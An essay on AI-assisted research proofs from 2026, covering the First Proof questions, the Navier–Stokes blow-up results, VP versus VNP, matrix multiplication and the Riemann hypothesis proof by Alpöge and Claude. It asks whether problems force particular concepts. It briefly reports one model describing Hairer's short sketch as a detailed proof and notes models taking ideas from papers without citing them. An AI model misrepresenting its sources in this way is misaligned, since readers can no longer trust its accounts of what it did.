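When two solvers use the same idea, their agreement is stronger evidence that the problem requires it if they share less background. If the problem does require the idea, every correct proof will contain it. If it doesn't, two solvers with nothing in common might still both use it 10% of the time, while two who had read the same papers might both use it 80% of the time. With these invented figures, agreement multiplies the odds that the problem requires the idea by 10 for the first pair and by only 1.25 for the second.

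If two correct proofs use different ideas, neither proof's ideas were necessary to solve the problem. But the solvers may still think alike, because many problems have several natural solutions. For example, one person could easily find both ways of adding up odd numbers.

### Ten questions with hidden proofs

*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), a set of research questions from February 2026, made it possible to compare AI attempts with human proofs that the models had not seen. Each question came up in the research of one of the organisers, who had found a proof of about five pages or less and had not put it online. The organisers first tried about 20 questions on AI models to find the limits of what the models could do, and kept ten. They published these with encrypted proofs, which they unlocked about a week later. Each question came with its concepts already defined,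 so models did not have to invent a framework.

The organisers put the final questions to Gemini 3.0 Deep Think and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. They judged the best answers to two of the ten, questions 9 and 10, to be essentially correct. Many other groups also tried the questions, but according to Nature the organisers did not officially verify those results. Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* explains that some solutions were nearly impossible to check and that it was sometimes hard to tell how much people had helped.

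For the second round, the organisers ran the tests themselves and had experts referee the answers. They planned another formal round for the end of the summer, according to Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact*. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) lists four competitors, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three academic systems that make repeated calls to public models. According to *ProofCouncil* (2026), the academic system of that name got six of the ten questions right, at about $350 each. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, queried once per question, solved four of the nine questions in the comparison at about $12 per query. These scores count correct proofs regardless of the ideas they use, so the organisers' comments on the first round are more useful here.

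### How the attempts compared with the authors' proofs

The closest match was on question 9. Joe Kileel of the University of Texas at Austin asked for polynomial equations that would test whether a large table of scaling factors comes from multiplying four short lists together. His equations require that, in certain matrices, the determinant formed from any five rows and five columns is zero. The model found the same equations but proved that they work by studying the problem's symmetries, whereas Kileel picked out particular equations and worked with them directly. Kileel points out that he and two colleagues had published a simpler version of the result in 2024, which would have given a model a head start. So the shared equations may come from that paper.

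For question 8, Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford University asked whether a surface in four-dimensional space made of flat faces, with four faces meeting at every corner, can always be smoothed while preserving a geometric property of the faces. The two best AI attempts smoothed the surface near each corner, as Abouzaid did, with essentially the same linear algebra, but both failed to fit the smoothed pieces together. One relied on keeping the regions around the corners apart from those around the edges, which is impossible because every edge runs into a corner. The other changed the surface near the edges while smoothing the corners, then used a method for the edges that needed their original shape.

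Abouzaid says lengthy calculations could repair both attempts but would become extremely burdensome in more general cases. His own proof avoids most of this work, and experts can easily extend it to other dimensions. The question didn't mention those dimensions, so it gave the model no reason to choose a method that extends to them.

In Question 2, Paul Nelson of Aarhus University asked for a single function that would make every integral in a family non-zero. In its best attempt, ChatGPT chose a suitable function and reduced the problem to the same remaining integral as Nelson. It then tried to make the quantity being integrated constant wherever it was not zero. This can't work even in the simplest case, where the integral is a Gauss sum, a sum of complex numbers that point in different directions.

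In the other cases, the literature explains much of the resemblance:

- On question 5, both the models and Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University closely followed the outline of an earlier paper. The models stated the right theorem, but their proofs had gaps.
- On question 10, the model gave a faster algorithm than Tamara Kolda had. She called its main insight obvious in hindsight, then searched and found the idea in an existing paper that the model had not cited.
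- On question 1, Martin Hairer had once posted a very short sketch of a proof on his homepage. The model quoted the sketch and described it as a detailed proof.

In question 3, Lauren Williams of Harvard University asked for a random process that visits different arrangements with frequencies given by a certain formula. The models used a standard recipe that works for any formula because it builds the formula into the rules of the process. Williams had explicitly ruled this out. On question 4, the model tried to adapt a known proof of a similar inequality but never found a counterpart to the proof's key step. On question 6, ChatGPT responded that it had no answer, and Gemini gave only a vague argument.

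Question 7 shows how a problem can narrow the choice of ideas without fixing it. Shmuel Weinberger of the University of Chicago asked whether groups of a certain kind can arise from a certain kind of space. The models argued that they can't, using only two general properties that such a space would have. But a known example has both properties and a group of this kind, so a valid proof must use more than those two properties. Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system, produced two proofs, and *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) classes one as invalid and the other as valid. The valid one uses KO-theory, an established but much more specialised tool. This fits the case for forced concepts, but it doesn't show that KO-theory is the only tool that would work.

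On at least four of the ten questions, a model used an important step that also appears in the author's proof, but it may have taken that step from the literature.

### The Navier–Stokes pair

In September 2026 two groups announced results about fluids within a day of each other. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid's velocity changes because of its own motion, pressure, internal friction and any outside force. The Euler equations leave out the friction. Both groups wanted to show that a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite in a finite time.

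Both used a technique called forcing, which means choosing a flow that blows up and then calculating the outside force that would produce it. This is hard because the force has to stay smooth while the speed becomes infinite. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the approach earlier, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

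Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge used forcing to show that solutions of the Euler equations can blow up, and posted drafts of three papers on 7 September. The next day OpenAI announced that its agents had used a similar method for the full Navier–Stokes equations. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that the agents had also solved the Euler problem by "totally different means" from the pair's.

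Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* reports that OpenAI began only after hearing rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough, which Buckmaster thought referred to his own project. The similarity between the two groups' methods is therefore less striking than if they had worked separately, although Buckmaster says that almost nobody else was pursuing this approach. OpenAI dates the rumours to 1 September and its proof to 5 September, about 88 hours after it launched the first agents. Bubeck denied that the company had used the pair's prompts or proofs to prompt its models.

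The groups also shared tools. Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on the problem for almost a year with Claude and with OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, where they mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol. They had put all their drafts into Codex. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes a statement in which Buckmaster says he asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on those sessions. He says the company told him that the model did not look up user data but did not answer his question about training.

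So OpenAI's model may have taken the idea of forcing from the published papers, from the pair's drafts or from neither. Even if nothing leaked, one of the pair's main tools was an earlier OpenAI model. The Euler proofs would be a more interesting comparison, because if Bubeck is right about them, that problem has at least two quite different solutions. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that 100 of OpenAI's roughly 10,000 agents started on the Euler equations, and that the agents solved them after about 50 hours before turning to the harder problem. Both groups therefore treated Euler as a sub-goal, but mathematicians already saw it as a step towards Navier–Stokes.

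In November Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a paper on blow-up without any outside force. At the time, they had not released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on, according to Hindustan Times. Their theorem is different from the one OpenAI proved, so their proof can't count as a second solution to the same problem.

### One model, two approaches

Two solvers may also take different routes even when both use the same AI. On 23 July 2026, Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai posted a proof about unclonable encryption, which uses quantum physics to stop an eavesdropper from turning one coded message into two readable copies. Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, posted a proof of the same result three hours and eighteen minutes later. UCSB's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day* reports that both papers credit the same AI model with the central idea. According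 to The Decoder's *Two teams solved the same quantum crypto problem using GPT-5.6*, the model was GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and the two papers took different approaches.

Ragavan had tried the problem himself a couple of years earlier and steered the model closely, so some of the difference may come from the people using the models. On Erdős problem 1196, by contrast, most repeated runs of a single model used a random chain. We need to know how much each model's proofs vary between runs before we conclude anything from a difference between two companies' models.

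### Two proofs that VP and VNP differ

On 24 November, Beijing time, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979. The conjecture compares two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The formulas for larger tables have many more terms, but they still differ only in that the permanent has no minus signs.

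Those signs make the determinant easy to calculate. If we add the first row to the second, the determinant becomes a(d + b) − b(c + a), which is still ad − bc. So we can simplify a large table row by row without changing the answer. The same step changes the permanent from ad + bc to ad + bc + 2ab, so the shortcut fails. VP is, roughly, the class of polynomials we can calculate with a reasonable number of additions and multiplications, and VNP is a larger class that includes the permanent. Both companies proved that the permanent is not in VP, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports.

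"Reasonable" here means at most about nᵏ steps for an n × n table, for some fixed k. Under Anthropic's bound, the number of steps must grow at least as fast as 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) for some positive constant c. Since nᵏ = 2^(k log n), the bound eventually exceeds nᵏ for every k. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3, which is slightly weaker but also enough. The different exponents suggest that the arguments differ somewhere, because the same argument would normally give the same bound.

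In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) says his first impression is that the techniques look similar, with some kind of compression followed by diagonalization. Georg Cantor used diagonalization in the nineteenth century to show that no list can contain every endless row of 0s and 1s. He changed the first digit of the first row, the second digit of the second row, and so on. The changed digits form a new row that differs from every row on the list. In complexity theory, a similar trick can produce a problem that no method of a given size can solve.

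In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Lance Fortnow describes only Anthropic's proof, which uses a variant of Volker Strassen's asymptotic spectrum to divide the problem into two cases, then settles one by an argument about matrix rank and the other by diagonalization. 张's news report *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (2026) says the two proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps, while 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026) describes their routes as different. These accounts are compatible, because "compression followed by diagonalization" is broad enough to cover two quite different arguments.

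OpenAI is unlikely to have copied Anthropic's release. It published only 3 hours and 47 minutes later, with about 440,000 lines of Lean, and just putting its Navier–Stokes proof into Lean had taken 17 hours. OpenAI could still have heard rumours about the result or the method before Anthropic's release.

Neither proof used geometric complexity theory, the best-known human plan for this problem. Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni designed that programme to separate the permanent from the determinant with algebraic geometry and representation theory. The two models instead used apparently similar strategies. The similarity could mean that those strategies suit the problem. But the models had largely the same literature to learn from, and perhaps similar training, so they may just tend to choose the same strategies.

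Amnon Shashua, who runs an AI company, said in Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence* that no human mathematician would have thought of the tools Claude chose, and he compared the proof to the "alien" moves of Go programs. But the tools that Fortnow lists are human ones, and Fortnow himself wrote a survey of diagonalization in 2000. Claude's choice of tools may well have been unexpected, which would make its approach unusual, but the concepts would still be human.

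### Matrix multiplication and its re-proofs

Multiplying two n × n matrices by the school method takes about n³ operations. In 1969 Strassen found a way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying this method repeatedly to larger matrices reduces the exponent from 3 to about 2.81. By 2024 other researchers had lowered it to about 2.37, and in October 2026 OpenAI published a method that lowers it to 9/4 for matrices of complex numbers.

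Outside researchers have since re-proved this result. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* also describes a separate proof that gives the same exponent in every field, meaning any number system where we can add, subtract, multiply and divide. The re-proofs came after OpenAI had published its answer and its argument, so they are not independent discoveries and are closer to attempts to understand OpenAI's work. The agreement on 9/4 isn't evidence of shared ideas either. In November OpenAI proved that no method can do better, so any proof that finds the best exponent has to find 9/4, whatever concepts it uses.

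The November proof contains better evidence of a shared sub-goal. It shows by contradiction that the exponent is at least 9/4, because a smaller exponent would allow an impossible amount of compression in the networks that check many separate lists for repeated entries. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, Ryan Williams of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed a second theorem inside this argument. The theorem is that a circuit made of simple logic gates needs at least n(log n)ᵃ gates, for some positive a, to tell whether a list of length n contains a repeat. Earlier bounds for comparable problems grew only in proportion to n, and researchers had been trying to beat them since the early 1970s.

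OpenAI had not announced the theorem, and Zamir says it is unclear whether anyone there had noticed its importance. The company's Lean code does not fully cover the theorem, though a separate preprint on 4 December stated a bound of the same kind. If the theorem holds up, an intermediate step the model needed was a result that people had wanted for its own sake. We would expect this if problems determine some of the sub-goals. But the general question was in the literature, so the model could have learned from people that such bounds were worth aiming for.

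The November proof also relies on a companion paper about the asymptotic spectrum, according to Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че е решена десетилетна математическа загадка за умножението на матрици*. Models from two companies therefore used this concept on different problems in the same week. Strassen developed it to study problems like matrix multiplication, so its use here is unsurprising. It is more interesting that Anthropic's model used it on the permanent, but both models could have learned it from the same papers.

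Thomas Bloom warns that such borrowing can be hard to see. Discussing another AI proof in The Decoder's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*, he says that models often take ideas and strategies from the literature without citing them, and that they generally start by trying to find and read every related paper. So two proofs that cite none of the same papers may still draw on the same source.

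### Masullo's draft

The Riemann hypothesis may allow a comparison between an AI-assisted proof and one written without AI. Alessandro Masullo had worked for almost 12 years on a generalised form of the hypothesis, which covers a wider family of functions than Alpöge and Claude's proof. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford University posted Masullo's 940-page draft, *The Music of the Primes*. Brian Conrad, Masullo's former doctoral supervisor, had been commenting on the manuscript for months, and the two had expected to spend about another year on it. Conrad has called Masullo's approach completely different from Alpöge and Claude's, which derives from an argument by Sergei Stepanov.

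Neither side seems to have copied the other. Masullo began long before Claude existed, and his draft was not public when Alpöge announced his result. But the draft is not yet a proof. It gives a formula that connects the zeros of a function (the points where it equals zero) with arithmetic data, and Masullo hopes to deduce from this where the zeros can lie. On page 522 he left himself a note to state and prove the main theorems about their location, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok*. About eight hours after posting the draft, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in the argument. He gave no details and did not say whether the strategy was sound. On 29 November, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) still described the draft as incomplete, with gaps in its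 logic.

If Masullo completes the proof by his own route, it will be good evidence that proving the Riemann hypothesis does not require one particular set of ideas. Shared background would strengthen that evidence, because people and models who have learned the same number theory are more likely to agree than to differ. For now, Masullo has only a different plan, and mathematicians have tried many since 1859. He still lacks the theorems that would establish where the zeros lie. Proving them might take the same concepts that Claude used, or it might be impossible by this route.

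## The proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the work of making it readable

By early December 2026, mathematicians knew roughly where Alpöge and Claude's proof starts, though not how all of it works. The proof was the third AI result on the Riemann hypothesis in four months. The first two were partial, but they came with papers that experts could read, so their ideas are easier to trace.

### What the hypothesis says

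The zeta function starts out as an endless sum:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

When s is 2, the sum is about 1.645. Unique factorisation connects the function to the primes. If we multiply 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/4ˢ + 1/8ˢ + … by 1 + 1/3ˢ + 1/9ˢ + …, and so on with one such sum for every prime, each term 1/nˢ appears exactly once, because each n is a product of primes in only one way.

The sum makes sense only when the real part of s is above 1, but there is exactly one smooth way to extend the function to all other complex numbers except 1. As *The Riemann Hypothesis and Prime Numbers* (2026) explains, the extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros, and at infinitely many other points, all with real parts between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis says that the real part of these other zeros is always 1/2. If we plot complex numbers on a plane,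 with the real part measured across and the imaginary part measured up, these zeros would then all lie on one vertical line, called the critical line. Computers had confirmed this for the first 12 trillion of these zeros, according to Infobae's *¿El mayor logro de la IA en matemática?* (2026).

The zeros matter because they control how far the number of primes strays from its expected value. A standard formula predicts about 37.6 billion primes among the first trillion whole numbers and is off by only 38,262, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026). Each zero adds a wave to this error. When counting primes up to x, the height of the wave from a zero with real part β grows roughly like x^β. Zeros off the line come in mirror-image pairs with real parts β and 1 − β, so the error is smallest if every β is 1/2. For numbers up to 10²⁴, a zero on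 the line gives waves of around 10¹², while one with real part 7/8 would give waves of around 10²¹.

### Two thirds of the zeros

Before 2026, mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie on the critical line. In August Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had raised this to 67.2%. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had asked the model to try to prove the full hypothesis and left all the mathematical choices to it. Claude's first 650 ideas failed. Sumner told it to try again, and about 60 copies of the model then worked together for a day and a half. They didn't prove the hypothesis, but their attempt produced the 67.2% bound.

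The proof used ideas that had already been published. In 1973 Hugh Montgomery introduced a way to study how the zeros are spaced, but it assumed that the hypothesis was true. Recent papers by Aryan and by Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh removed that assumption. Claude combined this work with Enrico Bombieri's 2000 paper, which used a quadratic form. This is a formula that assigns a positive or negative number to each function in a certain space. Zeros on the line correspond to directions in which the form is positive, and zeros off the line to directions in which it is negative.

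Claude then estimated the number of directions from two totals. In the simplest inequality of this sort, the number of non-zero entries in a list is at least the square of their sum divided by the sum of their squares. For the list 3, 2, 1, 0, 0 this gives 36/14, or about 2.6, so at least three entries are non-zero. We can use the inequality without knowing the individual entries, and Claude similarly didn't have to locate individual zeros. Anthropic says the unusual step was to treat the positive and negative directions together instead of separately.

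So this was a new argument built from known concepts, and mathematicians could soon use it themselves. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites an August paper by Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman on the result, a new proof of the two-thirds bound by Youness Lamzouri from September, and an October preprint by Knausgård that raises the figure to 67.35%.

However, even a proof that 100% of the zeros lie on the line in the limit would not have settled the hypothesis, because there could still be infinitely many exceptions. In the same sense, 100% of whole numbers are non-squares, although there are infinitely many squares. Anthropic said in August that it didn't expect these techniques to lead to a full proof.

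### What OpenAI proved in October

The quasi-Riemann hypothesis limits where the exceptions could be. It says that no zero has a real part above some fixed number less than 1. Infobae compares the region between real parts 0 and 1 to a road seen from above, with the zeros as cars. Mathematicians proved in 1896 that no car touches the edge of the road, but the strip beside the edge that they could prove empty got narrower further along the road. If we divide the road into eight equal lanes, OpenAI's proof shows that the two outer lanes are empty for their whole length.

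Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said a person who had done this would have earned "an instant Fields Medal", as Roberts reported in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*. Maksym Radziwiłł told Quanta that, in a sense, most of the consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from this weaker one. OpenAI's model produced most of the results in the October release from a single prompt, but Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) lists this proof among the few exceptions.

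News reports have sometimes treated two manuscripts as one. kwnorton (2026), in *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*, dates them to 30 September and 5 October. The earlier one proves that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The later one, which people edited for readability, proves the weaker bound 11/12. Hindustan Times describes a 199-page, AI-generated paper, which is probably the earlier manuscript. The 49-page proof that Radziwiłł condensed into half a page is probably the edited one. That proof uses techniques that he and Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech had developed, which gave him a head start in reading it, and half a page is enough only for readers who know those techniques.

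Liu (2026), in *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis*, goes through the 7/8 proof step by step. Wherever the zeta function is zero, 1/ζ(s) is infinite, so we can rule out zeros in a region by showing that 1/ζ(s) stays finite there. The proof does this by working out one average in two ways:

- The average uses the coefficients of the cubic theta function, a highly symmetrical function attached to a number system containing √−3. The symmetry limits how large the average can be.
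- Poisson summation, a standard formula that turns a sum over evenly spaced points into a sum over waves, splits the same average into a main part and a remainder. The main part contains 1/ζ(s), or the same expression for a related function.
- If the remainder is also small, the main part has to be small, so 1/ζ(s) can't become infinite.

The two calculations balance when the real part is 11/12 − ℓ/4, where ℓ measures the size of extra prime factors built into the average. With no extra factors, the boundary is 11/12. These factors can be added without an unwanted error term as long as ℓ is at most 1/6, and ℓ = 1/6 gives a boundary of 11/12 − 1/24 = 7/8.

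The proof has to establish the weaker bound of 11/12 first, because one estimate of the remainder works only if no zeros lie beyond 11/12. It can then use the extra factors to reach the stronger bound.

Liu, with help from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, adjusted the proof's settings and lowered the boundary from 0.875 to about 0.874957. He also proved that no other choice of settings can lower it further with the same estimates. The method therefore can't get close to 1/2 without stronger estimates or a different idea.

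In *Proof of Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q(i)*, Ji (2026) wanted a shorter and more readable proof. He replaced the system containing √−3 with the numbers a + bi, and sums connected with cubes with sums connected with fourth powers. He also cited a published estimate instead of deriving it, as OpenAI's proof had. The new boundary is 599/600, which makes the empty strip one seventy-fifth as wide as OpenAI's. So √−3 isn't needed to prove that some strip is empty, but it helped make the strip much wider. Ji kept the plan of calculating one sum in two ways.

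This detailed reading supports Jonathan Keating's judgement that people had already toyed with many of the proof's ideas. But he told Hindustan Times that, at first glance, the full proof from November uses "completely different ingredients".

### Stepanov's argument

Alpöge published the November proof with a four-page note, which Zvi quotes at length. According to the note, the argument descends from one by Sergei Stepanov. In 1969 Stepanov gave a new proof of a similar hypothesis for function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. André Weil had proved it in the 1940s using much more elaborate theory.

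In that setting, the hypothesis limits how many solutions an equation can have when we keep only remainders on division by a prime. Take y² = x³ − x modulo 13. There are 13 possible values of x, and on average each should give about one value of y, so we expect about 13 solutions. In fact there are 7:

- x = 0, 1 and 12 each make the right-hand side 0, which gives one solution each.
- x = 5 and 8 make it 3 and 10, which are both squares modulo 13, so they give two solutions each.
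- The other eight values of x give no solutions.

The count is 6 below the expected number. For this equation and a prime p, the hypothesis is that the difference is never more than 2√p, which is about 7.2 here. The square root corresponds to the 1/2 in the original hypothesis.

Stepanov's idea was to build a polynomial that has a zero of high multiplicity at every x he wanted to count. Multiplicity is the number of times a zero is repeated, so (x − 5)³ has a zero of multiplicity 3 at 5. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats. If the polynomial has degree 60 and a zero of multiplicity 10 at each point being counted, there can be at most six such points.

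Stepanov used calculus to check for repeated zeros, because both the polynomial and its derivative, or rate of change, are zero at a repeated zero. The argument fails at this step for whole numbers, because a whole number such as 12 is a constant and has no useful rate of change. Alpöge writes in the note that finding multiplicity among the whole numbers would be something like differentiating them.

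### A chain of theta lifts

Alpöge and Claude used theta lifts as a substitute. The simplest theta function is

θ(t) = 1 + 2(e^(−πt) + e^(−4πt) + e^(−9πt) + …)

where the numbers 1, 4, 9 and so on are the squares. It obeys the rule θ(1/t) = √t · θ(t). For example, θ(4) is about 1.000007 and θ(1/4) is about 2.000014, which is twice as much. Riemann used this symmetry to study the zeta function in 1859. Automorphic forms are functions with many symmetries of this general kind, sometimes in a large number of variables. A theta lift turns one automorphic form into another by multiplying it by a theta function that depends on both the old variables and the new ones, then averaging over the old ones.

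In the new proof, each lift does the job of one unit of multiplicity, so the proof uses many lifts in a row. Claude suggested a length of √X for the primes up to X, which is a million lifts when X is a trillion. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians, but added, "what else could it be?"

Textbook versions of Stepanov's proof suggest what he meant. With a multiplicity of m, the error in the count has one part proportional to m and another proportional to p/m. If p is a million and we ignore constants, the total is 10,100 for m = 100 or m = 10,000, but only 2,000 for m = 1,000. The best choice is therefore about √p. Someone who had already decided that lifts should imitate multiplicity could have guessed √X by analogy. It was probably harder to believe that such a long chain could work at all.

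Alpöge chose the two ideas to combine and their general setting, and he says Claude then surprised him dozens of times. Steven Strogatz of Cornell University compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse" in a news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*

But Alpöge's account of Claude's part in the proof is less reliable than his account of his own part. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that he admitted he had only a limited grasp of some of the mathematics, especially automorphic forms of higher rank, which have larger groups of symmetries. In a footnote, he warned that his description of Claude's parts came from a machine-written summary and "might make zero sense", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

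The note also includes a timeline, compiled by Claude, that runs from a "Stepanov determinant" on 6 October to the generalised hypothesis on 16 November. Zvi attributes the first entry to OpenAI's announcement of that day. If he is right, Alpöge and Claude took one of their starting points from another company's AI, although Stepanov's method was nearly sixty years old.

### Rubinstein's guide

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, who had independently checked the code, wrote a guide that explains the basic argument in 15 steps. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, the guide shows that the proof connects the distribution of primes with elliptic curves, complex multiplication and theta functions. A central idea is to construct objects that must be highly divisible but can't be very large.

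That looks like Stepanov's argument carried over to whole numbers. A polynomial with a zero of multiplicity m at 5 is divisible by (x − 5)ᵐ, so its degree is at least m unless it is zero everywhere. Likewise, a whole number divisible by 2¹⁰⁰ is either zero or at least 2¹⁰⁰ in size. Showing that a non-zero number has many divisors therefore gives a lower limit on its size, and any upper limit on its size restricts how many divisors it can have.

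The equation y² = x³ − x also defines an elliptic curve with complex multiplication, meaning it has an extra symmetry. If we replace x by −x and y by iy, both sides change sign and the equation still holds. Because of this symmetry, the number of solutions modulo a prime depends on how that prime behaves among the numbers a + bi. The prime 13 splits there into (3 + 2i)(3 − 2i), and the count modulo 13 was off by 6, which is twice 3. The prime 5 splits into (1 + 2i)(1 − 2i), and the count modulo 5 is off by 2, which is twice 1. But 7 doesn't split, and there are exactly 7 solutions modulo 7. Mathematicians call primes like 7 inert.

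Number theorists have long known about this connection between curves and primes, but its use in controlling the zeros of the zeta function is a surprise. Tao had thought a proof might need either new mathematics or a new connection, and judging from Rubinstein's guide so far, it seems to be more the connection. Tao was less accurate about timing, since Understanding AI reports that he had recently suggested 2050 for a proof with AI.

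James Maynard of the University of Oxford was more cautious when Hindustan Times asked him about the proof in November. He said it was too early to know how much of it was a conceptual breakthrough and how much used existing techniques, though it seemed to use "an awful lot of mathematics". IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he was "super excited" about the solution but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI.

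### From 17 million lines to 76,000

The original code has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). Four days after releasing it, Alpöge wrote on X that it "is full of garbage" and that he should have cleaned it up first, Hindustan Times reports. On 25 November, Luke Sernau of Anthropic, working with colleagues and Claude, published a version with 76,000 lines, less than 1% of the original length. It proves the same five main statements and has passed independent computer checks.

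Sernau's group also published a more readable version of about 300,000 lines, almost four times as long as the shortest one. Programs can shorten code by removing the steps and names that help a reader, so line count is a poor measure of how well people understand a proof.

We also have better evidence about how long a written version would be. Alpöge has since apologised for his figure of 250,000 pages, saying it was a joke, according to IBTimes Australia. Root.cz describes two attempts, one of 1,687 pages from a project called rh-lean-roadmap and one of 1,155 pages by the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki. Both let readers follow the argument step by step and compare it with the code. But AI did much of the writing, and no one had independently reviewed either in full by the end of November. A specialist could read a thousand pages in a few months, so the proof is within human reach, as it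 would not be at 250,000 pages.

Some mathematicians objected to releasing a proof before anyone understood it. Brian Conrad of Stanford University called this "frankly completely outrageous". Frank Calegari defended Alpöge, comparing him to someone who finds the right volume in a library of every possible book and takes it off the shelf, and wrote that the work on the hypothesis could now begin.

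### Holtz's six pages

The shortest account so far is the six-page *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, which Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, wrote with help from ChatGPT and posted on 2 December. According to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026), her account reduces the hypothesis to a single inequality about primes, using only results published before Alpöge's announcement.

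The inequality concerns a weighted sum of the von Mangoldt function, a function that also appeared in the solution of Erdős problem 1196. The sum measures the contribution of inert primes. Holtz samples the sum only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81 and so on, and multiplies its value at j⁴ by 4j³, a weight roughly equal to the gap before the next sample. From 100⁴ to 101⁴, for example, the gap is 4,060,401 and the weight is 4,000,000. Adding up the weighted samples therefore gives roughly the same result as adding up the values at every point.

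Holtz proves that the Riemann hypothesis is true if this total stays below about T^(2+ε) for every positive ε, where T is the scale of the sum. A zero off the critical line would add a wave to the sum that grows too fast, and the peaks would eventually exceed this bound. The wave would still be detectable when sampling only at fourth powers. The argument uses only the peaks, so it doesn't need a lower bound on the sum.

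Holtz's six pages don't prove that the total stays below the ceiling. For that, readers still need the 17-million-line Lean proof, with its long chain of theta lifts. Holtz separated the part of the argument that a trained reader can follow in an afternoon from the part that is still hard. This is useful digestion, because other people can now look for a simpler proof of the inequality on its own.

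Alpöge expects them to succeed. He has argued that the hypothesis "should be easy" and that any real difficulty proving it shows that mathematicians' current set-up is "just dumb". On this view, the proof is long because both people and Claude lack the right concepts, and a better definition might replace most of the machinery.

### Old ingredients and a possible new object

Every ingredient that readers have identified has a familiar name. Stepanov's argument, theta lifts and complex multiplication all come from human mathematics, so the proof doesn't look like the product of an alien framework. But the thousand pages that no one has fully reviewed may contain unfamiliar ingredients.

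The chain of lifts, which grows longer for larger primes, might still become a general object, as the von Mangoldt chain did. Mathematicians may need new definitions to describe what such chains have in common. Finding out whether the chain of lifts generalizes will take longer than it did for the von Mangoldt chain, because few people yet understand it well enough to use it for anything else.

The one early attempt to extend the method came from the company Axiom Math, which announced on 29 November that it had applied the method to the Dedekind zeta functions of two large classes of number systems. These functions sum over ideals instead of whole numbers. In the system a + b√−5, for example, the ideals P, Q and Q′ contribute 1/2ˢ, 1/3ˢ and 1/3ˢ, because dividing by them leaves 2, 3 and 3 possible remainders. An independent check confirmed that the code compiles and relies on exactly three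 outside results, as Axiom had said, but someone still has to confirm that the code states those results correctly. The extension suggests that the method isn't limited to one function, but Dedekind zeta functions are so closely related to Riemann's that we still don't know whether the chain will be useful in other parts of mathematics.

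## Tests that could tell the explanations apart

Even if mathematicians find only familiar concepts in Alpöge and Claude's proof, they won't know whether the problem required those concepts or Claude used them because it had learned them. More successes on famous problems won't settle this if the solver had already learned the concepts. Hiding the solution, as First Proof did, doesn't help either, because the models had still learned the vocabulary the solution was written in. We need to test solvers that have never been exposed to a concept on a problem that people needed that concept to solve.

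### Models trained on old texts

We could train a capable language model only on mathematics written up to 1840, before people had the concept of an ideal, and ask it to repair unique factorisation where it fails. If the problem requires that concept, the model should invent something equivalent. If models mainly inherit their concepts from human texts, it should get stuck or work through each case separately. If machines tend to form other concepts, it should find a repair that we struggle to translate.

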